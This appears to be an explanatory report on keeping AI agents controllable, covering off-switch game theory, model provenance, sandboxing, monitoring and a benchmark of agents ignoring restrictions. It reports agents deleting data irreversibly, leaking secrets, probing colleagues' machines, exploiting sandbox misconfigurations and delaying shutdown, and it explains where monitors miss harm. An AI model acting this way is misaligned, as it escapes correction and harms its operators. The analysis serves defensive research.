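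The agent does best by deferring, because it learns something from the analyst's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses what is best for them, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real analysts make mistakes. If she wrongly rejects good requests and wrongly approves bad ones at the same rate e, deferring is worth

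0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

Deferring is worth zero when e is 6/14, or about 43%. If she errs more often than that, the agent does better to switch itself off. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth −1.

An agent that is more confident in its proposal will tolerate fewer mistakes. The next table keeps the same payoffs and changes only how confident the agent is that the request is good.

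| Chance that the request is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring is not the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the last row, an analyst who is wrong three times in a hundred is no longer worth asking. Not asking her is sensible if the agent's 99% confidence is accurate. But the incentive to defer is reliable only if the agent is well calibrated, because an overconfident agent will ignore the analyst in exactly the cases where she would have corrected it.

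Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot rely on making the agent doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out what the agent should do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that this choice depends on five statistics.

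### Objections to the off-switch argument

The incentive to defer can disappear if the agent has the wrong idea of what people might want. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed a game in which a programming error reverses a sign in one agent in ten. In half of those cases, the faulty agent does something that loses 50 points, whatever the person tells it, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since nobody can gain more than 2 points in the game, no instructions can make the person's average result positive.

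The faulty agent is uncertain about what the person wants, as the theory recommends, but it considers the wrong possibilities, so it learns nothing useful from being told to stop. Carey found that a hard-wired rule to shut down on command restored a positive average of 0.9, provided the agent could not avoid situations where people could give the command. He concluded that designers should prefer a small safeguard they can verify to a guarantee that requires the agent's whole picture of human values to be right. His advice is the opposite of DARPA's preference for control inside the model, and it is good advice as long as nobody can verify what a model has learned.

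*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reports a related result. An agent obeys less than it should if its model of a person's preferences leaves out something that matters, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant features. The paper recommends including too many features rather than too few. An agent with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a woman wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the agent knows which system its code is for.

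| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the agent always asks, she should say yes only when she has the new system, and the average value is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since running it does little harm even when it is the wrong choice. So an agent that serves a perfectly rational person may still do best by sometimes not asking.

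The simplest remedy is for the agent to say what it knows. Garber and colleagues proved that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. In the office, a request for approval should therefore include the evidence for both harbours. Partial measures are less reliable, as the same researchers found cases where giving the person more information, or letting the person and the agent exchange short messages, made the agent defer less.

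*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two further problems. An agent may misunderstand the person's answer, for instance by mistaking a "no" for a "yes" on a noisy line. It may also follow a decision rule that gives special weight to the worst outcome, in which case it can rationally avoid new information because it might be misleading. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that the original result requires a single round of play and no penalty for asking for feedback. In the last row of the first table, asking a perfect judge gains only 0.2 points, so a penalty above 0.2 points for using her time would make the agent stop asking.

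Some researchers have tried to build deference in more directly. They call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the original definition also required the agent not to deceive its programmers, to repair broken safety measures and to preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five goals in strict order instead of adding them together, so no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. It proves that this works in the game of Garber and colleagues and extends the guarantees to longer interactions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates and shutdown.

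It is hard to do this without giving the agent some other unwanted incentive. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proved that, under conditions that seem harmless, an agent will often try either to prevent people from pressing its off switch or to make them press it, depending on whether it expects to do better switched on or off.

Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that drops something disgusting when its owner asks. The dog would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it once asked, and an agent's preferences could depend on requests in the same way. Thorstad also argues that the proposed technical solutions greatly reduce performance, and that the case for accepting this loss needs more evidence. For the office, how much performance is worth giving up depends on the job, because an agent that sorts routine reports needs less protection than one that can task a satellite.

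All these proofs concern agents with explicit goals and decision rules. Neth observes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such rules. The theorems can help developers decide what behaviour to train for, but they cannot show that a trained model has it. For that, developers have to test the model itself, including how it responds when told to stop while running.

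### Fine-tuning and representation engineering

DARPA suggests several ways to make a model steerable from within. Fine-tuning, the most familiar, means further training on a chosen set of examples or rewards. The calibration experiment described earlier shows both its promise and its side effects. The researchers tried many rewards, including modified versions of the standard scores:

| Reward used in fine-tuning | Correct answers | Expected calibration error |
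|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 0.51 |
| Logarithmic score | 0% | 0.005 |
| Brier score | 0% | 0.05 |
| Brier-2 | 7% | 0.08 |
| Log-1 | 18% | 0.15 |

Log-1 doubled the number of correct answers and removed most of the calibration error, so fine-tuning can improve both accuracy and calibration. But no reward in the table was best on both. A team that reported only calibration would have chosen the reward that made the model useless. An average error of 0.15 is far too large for an agent that must decide whether its chance of being wrong is above 0.5%.

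Fine-tuning for one skill can harm another. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite results from AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of unanswerable questions, showing that training models to reason could make them worse at declining to answer. They also cite evidence that training on human feedback distorts a model's internal probabilities. But extra reasoning while answering may help. In their own tests, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but worsened slightly to 0.121 at the highest. Developers therefore need to measure deferral again after every round of training, whatever its purpose.

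Representation engineering reads or adjusts a model's internal activity directly. Researchers might give a model many questions it can answer and many it cannot, record its internal activity, and subtract the average for the first group from the average for the second. The difference is a pattern associated with not knowing. They can then estimate the model's uncertainty on a new question by measuring how strongly the pattern appears. They can also add some of the pattern while the model works, to make it more likely to decline or ask. An operator could turn this adjustment up for a risky task and down for a routine one, without retraining the model.

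Some evidence suggests that models contain internal patterns that could help them recognise their limits. Naru News reports that Anthropic studied a model in which a "don't know" circuit was on by default. When a familiar name appeared, a "known" signal turned the circuit off. That signal could also respond to a name the model recognised but had little information about, and the model then invented an answer.

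This failure matters for deferral because the model mistakes familiarity for knowledge. The agent in the office might recognise the name of a well-known port and act confidently on a report about a smaller one nearby. If engineers strengthened the "don't know" pattern to prevent this, the agent would probably also stop to ask about many requests it had got right, at $50 each. The pattern might also fail in a new region or language if the researchers had found it using different kinds of question.

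Representation engineering has a much shorter record than fine-tuning as a way to make agents ask for help. The study Nanda discussed suggests that activation steering can change a model's behaviour, but an agency would still need to know how often the change fails, what else it affects and whether it lasts when the mission changes. For now, reading the model's internal signals looks safer than changing them. A faulty reading may trigger an unnecessary review or miss a warning, but it leaves the rest of the agent's behaviour as the office tested it.

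## How can operators know what is running and what has changed?

A test of an AI agent measures only the version tested. Suppose the intelligence office tests its agent in March and finds an unwanted action in 2% of tasks, such as a search of a database the analyst never mentioned. By June the developer has updated the model, a contractor has trained it further on the office's reports, and someone has connected it to a new mapping tool. The 2% figure may no longer be accurate for the agent the office is now running.

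In its second control challenge, DARPA asks for a record of a system's origin and changes, which it calls "provenance", from training through to deployment. Officials should be able to find out exactly what is running, which parts were written by people and which by AI, what has changed since the last version, and how the change affects risk. DARPA suggests cryptographic signing, secure registries, reproducible training and behavioural comparison between versions. The first three can help an office establish which files it has, but it has to run those files to learn how they behave.

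### From base model to working agent

The analyst's agent passes through several hands before she uses it, and each of them can change it without leaving a record.

| Stage | What happens | How a change could go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A developer trains and releases a model | The developer replaces the file but keeps its name |
| Fine-tuning | A contractor trains the model on past reports | The contractor adds a batch of examples without listing it |
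| Compression | An engineer shrinks the model to fit the office's machines | The engineer uses a different program or setting |
| Instructions and tools | Staff write standing instructions and connect databases | A supplier changes what its search tool returns |
| Updates | The office installs new versions | One machine keeps running the old version |

The office can check the model file only if it holds a copy. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the analyst sees only the model's name and its answers. The White House memorandum has a rule against unapproved changes, but an office that cannot inspect the file still has to take the company's word that nothing has changed, or keep testing the model.

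### What a signature proves

Signing starts with a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The developer lists the hashes of all the model's files and signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a common format for this in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. One signature can cover the model's weights, settings and datasets.

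If the check succeeds, the office knows that the files came from whoever holds the key and have not changed since that person signed them. It does not know whether the model behaves well, since an agent that leaks secrets can still have a valid signature. An insider could also have altered the model before anyone signed it, so in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. It also advises users to check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

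Developers can sign statements about a model too, such as which data they used or what score it reached on a test. The signature proves who made the statement, but not that it is true. If the statement turns out to be false, the office can at least stop trusting the developer that signed it.

The chain of signatures often breaks when a model is compressed. Engineers compress, or "quantise", a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it fits on smaller machines. As Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the developer usually signs the original while a third party makes the compressed copy that people use. The third party can sign its copy, but that signature doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original. The office can avoid this problem by making its own compressed copy from the signed original.

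### What a registry adds

A registry is a store of approved versions with their hashes, signatures and dates. If the office's machines load only versions in the registry, staff can tell which version is running and return to an earlier one when an update goes wrong. The Coalition for Secure AI wants registries to check signatures themselves and reject files whose signatures are invalid or incomplete.

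A registry entry proves only that someone admitted the file under the registry's rules. Central stores are also attractive targets for attackers, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). Signatures limit the damage, because a signed file will fail the check against the developer's key if an intruder alters it. But a registry can still mistakenly supply an outdated version with a valid signature.

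Public registries often contain little of a model's history. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Only 29.6% had a base model listed, though some of the others may not have had one, and only 7.1% had their training datasets listed. An office that downloads one of these models often can't trace its first two stages.

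### Can anyone rebuild the model?

The strongest check on a file is to rebuild it from the recorded inputs and compare hashes. If they match, the file is exactly what those inputs produce. Volunteers and developers have made this routine for much ordinary software, including more than 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system. A match doesn't show that the inputs were good, since bad training data would produce the same bad model every time.

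AI models are harder to rebuild because computers round numbers as they calculate. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and training involves a vast number of additions spread across many processors. Liu and Tsai found that rounding causes problems even in compression, which is far simpler than training. They examined 198 of the most popular repositories of compressed models in one format, and none contained enough information for an outsider to rebuild the file from it.

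Better records would solve much of this. Liu and Tsai studied four repositories that disclosed their main inputs, but could not rebuild any of the target compressed files from that information alone. When they supplied two missing details, a rounding setting and the exact recipe for compressing each part of the model, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly. They could not exactly recompute the calibration data, the statistics that engineers collect by running the model over a body of text. This suggests that training may be hard to reproduce, because it requires much more computation of this kind.

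The office could not afford to repeat a frontier training run. It could repeat the contractor's fine-tuning, but a roughly similar result would not be enough. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) ran one training procedure three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The share of tasks in which the resulting agents chose a destructive action first ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Test results for one of those agents would be a poor guide to how the others behave, so the office has to test the exact file it plans to use.

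### Comparing how two versions behave

To compare versions, the office gives both of them the same kinds of task and counts the unwanted actions. Suppose the approved version takes one in 2% of tasks, and the office wants to notice if an update raises the rate to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 3% (the power). The number of runs it needs of each version is

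**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 runs of each version. The office would expect about 76 unwanted actions from the old version and 114 from the new one.

| Old rate | New rate | Runs of each version |
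|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

With only 1,000 runs of each version, the office would miss the rise from 2% to 3% about seven times in ten. A report of "no significant difference" is therefore of little use unless it includes the number of runs. The runs also have to be independent. If the office repeats 100 tasks 38 times each, it will learn a lot about those 100 tasks but much less about the rest of the agent's work. Detecting very rare failures requires other methods.

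Small changes can also add up. Suppose ten updates each raise the rate by 0.2 percentage points, taking it from 2% to 4%. A comparison with 3,800 runs of each version would have less than a 10% chance of detecting any single step, but it would almost certainly detect the full increase. So the office should keep the version it originally approved and compare each update with both that version and the previous one.

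The choice of what to measure can matter more than the number of runs. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned a Llama model on AI-generated records of agents at work, some of which included harmful actions. The model's rate of leaking confidential information in a test story rose from 4.6% to 24.9%, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not fall. An operator could usually detect a rise that large with a few dozen runs of the leaking test, but could not detect it with MMLU, however many questions they used.

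The effect of an update can also depend on the agent's standing instructions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model that then mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals. When they changed the model's name and maker in its instructions, the figure was 1%. An office that tests an update without its own instructions and tools could miss a change that the analyst would see every day.

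### When AI systems make the parts

AI agents now write code, generate training data and fine-tune other models, which makes it harder to answer DARPA's question about who wrote what. A programmer who accepts an agent's code usually submits it from her own account, so her signature wouldn't show that the agent contributed. To record that, her tools would have to label the code when the agent writes it.

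The office needs to know which model produced its training data and with what instructions, not just that the data is "AI-written". Dixit had two models generate harmless records from the same tasks and instructions. A model trained on records from Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked information 15.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% for one trained on records from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

People can read and test AI-written code, but reading training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In "subliminal learning", a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or person and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student",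 which started out as the same model, on 10,000 of these sequences. In one case the student named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. For the panda preference, a simple classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones (AUROC 0.53). But the effect varied widely, and one of the three models tested showed almost none.

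A model can also pass on a preference through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's paraphrases of other texts. The students' preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and a preference could transfer even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

Dang and colleagues tested a more worrying trait, a tendency to delete things. They trained a teacher agent to have this tendency, gave it safe tasks and threw out every record that mentioned deletion. A student trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of that increase came from this kind of training in general. But when agents could investigate before acting, 33.9% of the student's sessions still ended with something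 irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Having an AI auditor check the records did not prevent the student from picking up the trait.

The researchers' filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's records, but less than 1% of the comparison teachers' records. An office that kept only the final dataset would have lost this warning sign. Dixit also found that a dataset's history matters. Removing the harmful actions from the records still left a leak rate of 24.6%, compared with 15.5% for records that were harmless from the start.

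Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained the whole model. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it after training all of a small model. They also found it, though usually weaker, between models with different starting weights, training data and sizes. Among students that clearly picked up the preference, it rose by a median of 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and by less than one point when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data.

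Most of these experiments used small models and traits that the researchers had planted, so they don't show how often this happens by accident in commercial training. Even if Nief and colleagues are right, the office should take the risk seriously, because a contractor may well choose LoRA to save money. The office can reduce the risk by generating its data with an unrelated model and testing that model first. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can pass to a student even when the teacher only scores the student's own text, in which case there is no teacher-written data to inspect.

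AI systems can also produce new versions faster than an office can test them. If an agent fine-tuned the model every night, testing each new version with 3,800 runs would require about 1.4 million runs a year. The office would probably have to group the changes into fewer updates.

### Standards and their adoption

A software bill of materials is a list of a program's components. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary version for AI. It covers areas including models, datasets, infrastructure and security. For each model, it includes the version, hash and lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from.

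Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum, and that some of its 48 fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended. They describe practical use of bills of materials for AI as "nascent", although the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already hold information about AI models. Bills of materials for ordinary software are further ahead, and in July the US National Security Agency helped write an updated list of their minimum elements (NSA, 2026).

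Signing has spread faster. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, and OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the signing format, has integrated the format into Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. But when Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format, they left recording the sources of training data for a later version. A buyer can therefore confirm that a model came from NVIDIA more easily than find out what data it was trained on.

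An agency could demand more through its contracts and refuse any update that lacks a hash, the name of the parent model, or the names of any models that generated or scored the training data. Friedman and Leiserson warn that demands made before the industry agrees on a minimum could lead suppliers to collect a lot of data of little use, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

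## Can an agent be kept within limits and stopped in time?

An office that knows which version of an agent it is running still has to decide what the agent may access and how to stop it if it goes wrong. DARPA's third control challenge concerns sandboxes, which set limits before the agent starts work. Its fourth concerns runtime intervention, which corrects or stops the agent while it works within those limits. A tight sandbox also makes intervention easier, because an agent with little access does less damage while people work out what is happening.

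DARPA wants sandbox designs that go beyond "best practices" and are "provably secure-by-construction", without making the agent much less useful on a mission. Engineers already know how to build parts of such a system, but deciding what the agent should be allowed to do is often harder.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Suppose the agent in the intelligence office could search eight databases, but today's task needs two. The office can instruct the agent to use only those two, which works if the agent complies. If the office instead gives the agent an account that opens only those two, the database server will reject requests to search the other six, whatever the agent tries.

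How long access lasts also matters. If the agent needs customs records for one hour a week, permanent access leaves them open to it for the other 167 hours. A login that expires after an hour cuts the total time the records are open by more than 99%.

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent that can both read secret files and send messages outside the building could leak the files, while an agent with only one of those permissions could not leak them alone. The office can divide the work between two agents, but it must then control what they pass to each other.

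OpenAI tightened permissions in this way after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company reduced standing privileges (permissions that stay in place when no task is using them). It also began separating its networks so that compromising one job would not automatically give access to others.

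The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) lists least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents. It finds that the practices behind the principles vary considerably in maturity, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. An agency could therefore reduce its risk a good deal without waiting for universities to develop new sandboxes.

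Narrow permissions slow the work down. Suppose one task in ten needs a third database, and the analyst takes five minutes to approve the request. The average delay is 30 seconds a task, which is tolerable. If most tasks need extra access, the analyst will probably start granting it all in advance, and the agent will have standing privileges again.

### Keeping secrets from flowing downwards

Permissions determine which files an agent can open, but not what happens to the contents afterward. An agent that works at several classification levels needs a further limit. The strictest version is non-interference, which the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that nothing visible at a lower level depends on secrets from a higher one.

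Let H be all the secret material the system reads, L the unclassified material, and O(H, L) everything that people at the lower level can observe. Non-interference requires that

**O(H₁, L) = O(H₂, L)**

for any two sets of secrets, H₁ and H₂, and any unclassified material L.

Suppose the agent reads a secret report about a shipment from a northern harbour and then writes an unclassified summary of the morning's newspapers. Engineers can run it again with a secret report that names a southern harbour instead. If the summary changes by even one word, information from the secret report has leaked into it. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the engineers would have to fix the random choices or compare the probabilities of different summaries.

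People at the lower level can observe more than the text. If the summary arrives at 9:00 on quiet days and at 9:20 when the agent is busy with secret reports, they can infer from a late summary that there are secret reports. They can also infer something about the southern harbour if the agent refuses to discuss it but will discuss every other harbour.

Tests like this can find leaks but can't rule them out, because the engineers can't try every possible secret. Separating the work is more reliable. One agent reads only unclassified material and writes the newspaper summary. Another reads everything but can write only to the secret network. Information can then pass from unclassified material to the secret network but not back, and the office doesn't have to trust either agent to be discreet, as long as the barrier between them holds.

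Strict non-interference would also forbid some of the agent's most useful work, such as requesting a satellite image because of something it read in a secret report. The office therefore needs a controlled exception, called declassification, in which a person or a fixed rule releases specified information to the lower level.

Engineers can at least limit how much each release could reveal. If the request form offers 16 harbours, four priority levels and 24 times of day, the agent can send 16 × 4 × 24 = 1,536 different requests, so each can reveal at most log₂ 1,536, or about 10.6 bits of information. A 200-character comment box that accepted only letters and spaces could carry about 950 bits. Removing the box would cut the channel's capacity far more than filtering it for classified phrases. The number of bits does not measure the damage, because choosing one harbour out of 16 takes only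 four bits and the harbour may be the whole secret.

### What can a proof cover?

A formal proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by a computer, that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody tried.

Sandboxes are well suited to proof because engineers can treat the agent as a black box that might attempt anything. If they prove that a database gateway rejects every request outside an approved list, the result holds for an aligned agent, a misaligned one, and a future model that is much more capable. Most other safeguards weaken as AI systems improve.

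The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its code met its specification, and they later proved that it could enforce limits on information flow. Nobody has been able to produce such a proof for an agent's own conduct, because a frontier model has billions of numbers, compared with seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code, and there is no complete specification of good behaviour.

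Even a correct proof about a sandbox depends on several assumptions:

- **The hardware behaves as the proof describes it.** A faulty chip can break a limit that the software enforces perfectly.
- **The proof covers every way information can get out.** The seL4 proof of information flow left out leaks through timing, such as the summary that arrives 20 minutes late.
- **Staff have set the system up correctly.** In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reports on automated checks of its recent internal evaluations. Where it had used its sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources it was not supposed to. It did find mistakes in how people had configured the sandboxes, and models had made use of them, although none of these cases compromised an outside system.
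- **The labels and permission lists are right.** If a clerk marks a secret report as unclassified, a perfect barrier will let it through.

A proof about the sandbox also does not cover harm that the agent does within its permissions, such as burying an urgent report. To catch that, a person or another system has to monitor what the agent does.

### Why not check every action?

Suppose the office expands, and its agents now take 10,000 actions an hour. If a person needs two minutes to review each one, reviewing an hour's actions would take 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, so the office would need 334 reviewers working at all times. If they reviewed only the riskiest 1%, or 100 actions an hour, the work would take 200 minutes and need four reviewers.

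| | Actions reviewed per hour | Reviewers at their desks | Staff for round-the-clock cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 334 | About 1,400 |
| Riskiest 1% | 100 | 4 | 17 |

The last column assumes a 40-hour week with no holidays or sick leave, so the real numbers would be higher.

Even with 1,400 more people, full review would be impractical because the agent has to wait for each decision. An agent that takes 50 actions in a row, at two seconds each, finishes in less than two minutes. With a two-minute review before every action, it would take more than an hour and a half. Even an automated check that took one second would make the task take 50% longer. DARPA says the delay from checking every action in advance could be "prohibitive" at scale.

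Four reviewers are also barely enough for the riskiest 1% of actions, because work does not arrive evenly. If actions come in at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about two minutes before review starts. A fifth reviewer would cut the wait to about 24 seconds. An office staffed for the average load will have long queues during a crisis, when delays do the most harm.

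DARPA suggests combining three methods. In risk-tiered verification, the agent needs advance approval only for high-stakes actions. In asynchronous monitoring, the agent keeps working while a monitor checks its recent actions, which is reasonable if staff can reverse a mistake. In statistical auditing, people check a random sample of the agent's past actions. All three save time by letting most actions go ahead without a prior check, so the office has to know which actions can safely skip it.

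### The saving depends on the ranking

Suppose ten of the 10,000 actions each hour are harmful. Four reviewers can stop all ten only if the ranking puts all ten in the riskiest 1%. The table shows how many harmful actions get through each hour.

| Share of harmful actions ranked in the top 1% | Get through if reviewers catch everything they see | Get through if reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
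| 1% (random ranking) | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The four reviewers accomplish almost nothing if the ranking is random, however careful they are. Their own mistakes become the main problem when the ranking is excellent, and automation bias is a reason to expect some.

Very good rankings are hard to achieve. AUROC, used earlier to measure how well right answers are separated from wrong ones, is here the chance that a random harmful action ranks above a random harmless one. Suppose the risk scores of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.83, which would look respectable in many research papers, only about 16% of the harmful actions would fall in the top 1%. To get 90% of them there, the office would need an AUROC of about 0.995. The office should therefore judge a monitor by the share of harmful actions it catches at the review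 rate the office can sustain, rather than by its AUROC.

The office can prevent some harm with simple rules, such as requiring approval for every satellite request and every permanent deletion, since a mistake in either is costly or irreversible. Such rules do not depend on a model's judgement, but they miss harm that comes from an ordinary action in an unusual place or builds up across many actions. For example, 300 searches for one official's friends, travel and finances amount to a file on that person, but a monitor that scores each search separately may rate all 300 as safe.

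OpenAI tested a new monitoring system for long-running agents by replaying a small set of situations from internal use in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other live machines without a good reason, and it tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. A longer series of such steps might be serious even if each one may well be minor. Replaying known cases also tests a monitor on kinds of misbehaviour that people have already noticed, so it may perform worse on new kinds.

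Random audits can show when a ranking has stopped working, but small ones are bad at confirming that everything is fine. One reviewer can check 30 of the unreviewed actions an hour. If the ranking has failed completely and ten harmful actions get through every hour, the reviewer should find one about every 33 hours. If only one gets through an hour, finding an example would take about two weeks of continuous checking.

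### Pausing, redirecting and withdrawing permission

Once a monitor or a person notices a problem, DARPA says the office can respond with measures such as new instructions from the system, activation steering and the automatic removal of tools. DARPA also wants ways to pause an agent or return it to its intended path.

| Response | What happens | Must the agent comply? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
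| Redirect by instruction | The agent receives a new command | Yes | It may acknowledge the command and carry on |
| Activation steering | Software changes the model's internal signals | No, but the change must have the intended effect | It may also change unrelated behaviour |
| Withdraw a permission | A server stops accepting certain requests | No | The agent may look for another route or leave the task half done |
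| Pause | The system stops running the model but keeps its work | No | The situation may change in the meantime |
| End the task | The system stops the model for good | No | Staff have to clean up and start again |

Revoking an agent's access is the most reliable way to enforce a narrow ban. When the head of the unit learned at 10:40 that the agent was searching a forbidden database, she could have revoked its access instead of asking it to stop. Somebody would still have to find any copies the agent had made of itself and any programs it had started, because those could keep running after the agent lost access.

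Stopping an agent abruptly can itself do harm. Suppose the crisis has moved to the port, and the agent is switching a satellite pass from the border to the harbour. If someone stops the agent after it has cancelled the border pass but before it has booked the harbour one, the office gets neither image. The problem is more urgent when an agent is flying an aircraft, because an aircraft cannot simply stop. It needs something safe to fall back on, such as level flight or a pilot who takes over.

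Engineers can reduce this danger by designing tasks with safe places to stop. The booking system could make the cancellation and the new booking a single operation, so that either both happen or neither does. The office could also give the agent ten seconds to reach a safe point, then cut it off whether or not it has reached one. The time limit matters because an agent that decides for itself when it is safe to stop could keep delaying the shutdown.

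False alarms are another reason not to end every suspicious task. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions but also flags one harmless action in 1,000. At 10,000 actions an hour, it will raise about 11 alarms an hour, ten of them false. If every alarm ended a task, staff would soon look for a way to turn the monitor off. A brief pause disrupts work much less, so the office can use it on weaker evidence and save the permanent stop for cases a person has confirmed.

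### Do agents yield when people restrict them?

Instructions can redirect an agent only if it follows them. Li and colleagues, whose definition of controllability centres on following such instructions, published ControlBench in May 2026 to test whether agents do. It has 900 high-risk tasks, 150 in each of six categories. Each task combines a goal, a restriction, a forbidden behaviour, and a test of whether the agent carried on regardless. They tested agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

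They then repeated the tests with two kinds of added safeguard. SafeSkills are publicly available safety add-ons for OpenClaw. AutoSkills uses an automated system to choose the agent's add-ons and mediate its actions.

| Share of tasks in which the agent failed to yield | No added safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 tasks | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 93% | 90% | 91% |
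| Keeping unauthorised access to a system | 75% | 71% | 72% |

In a third category, extracting hidden instructions and private settings, the rate stayed at about 60–63% in all three versions. Since the categories are equal in size, the other three must have averaged about 50% without safeguards and about 42% with SafeSkills. The safeguards apparently helped most with violations that are easy to recognise and very little with attempts to gather information, where each step can look innocent.

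The overall improvement is small enough that chance might explain some of it. With 900 tasks, if the results for each version were independent, chance could plausibly produce differences of up to about 4.5 percentage points. The five-point gain from SafeSkills is just above that range, and the four-point gain from AutoSkills is just inside it. Because every version faced the same tasks, comparing results task by task could detect smaller differences.

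Li and colleagues chose tasks likely to cause trouble, so their 63% figure is not the chance that an agent will ignore an order to stop. They started with prompts designed to get models to misbehave, and people then selected and revised the best candidates. The agents would presumably fail far less often in ordinary office work.

The design also makes it hard to tell disobedience from a willingness to help with a harmful request. The restriction appeared in the same text as the task, so the agent had conflicting instructions from the start, unlike an agent whose operator stops it halfway through a legitimate job. All three versions included the restriction, so the results do not show how much it changed the agents' behaviour. Because every task called for restraint, an agent that did nothing would have scored perfectly, even though Li and colleagues' definition requires a controllable agent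 to stay useful.

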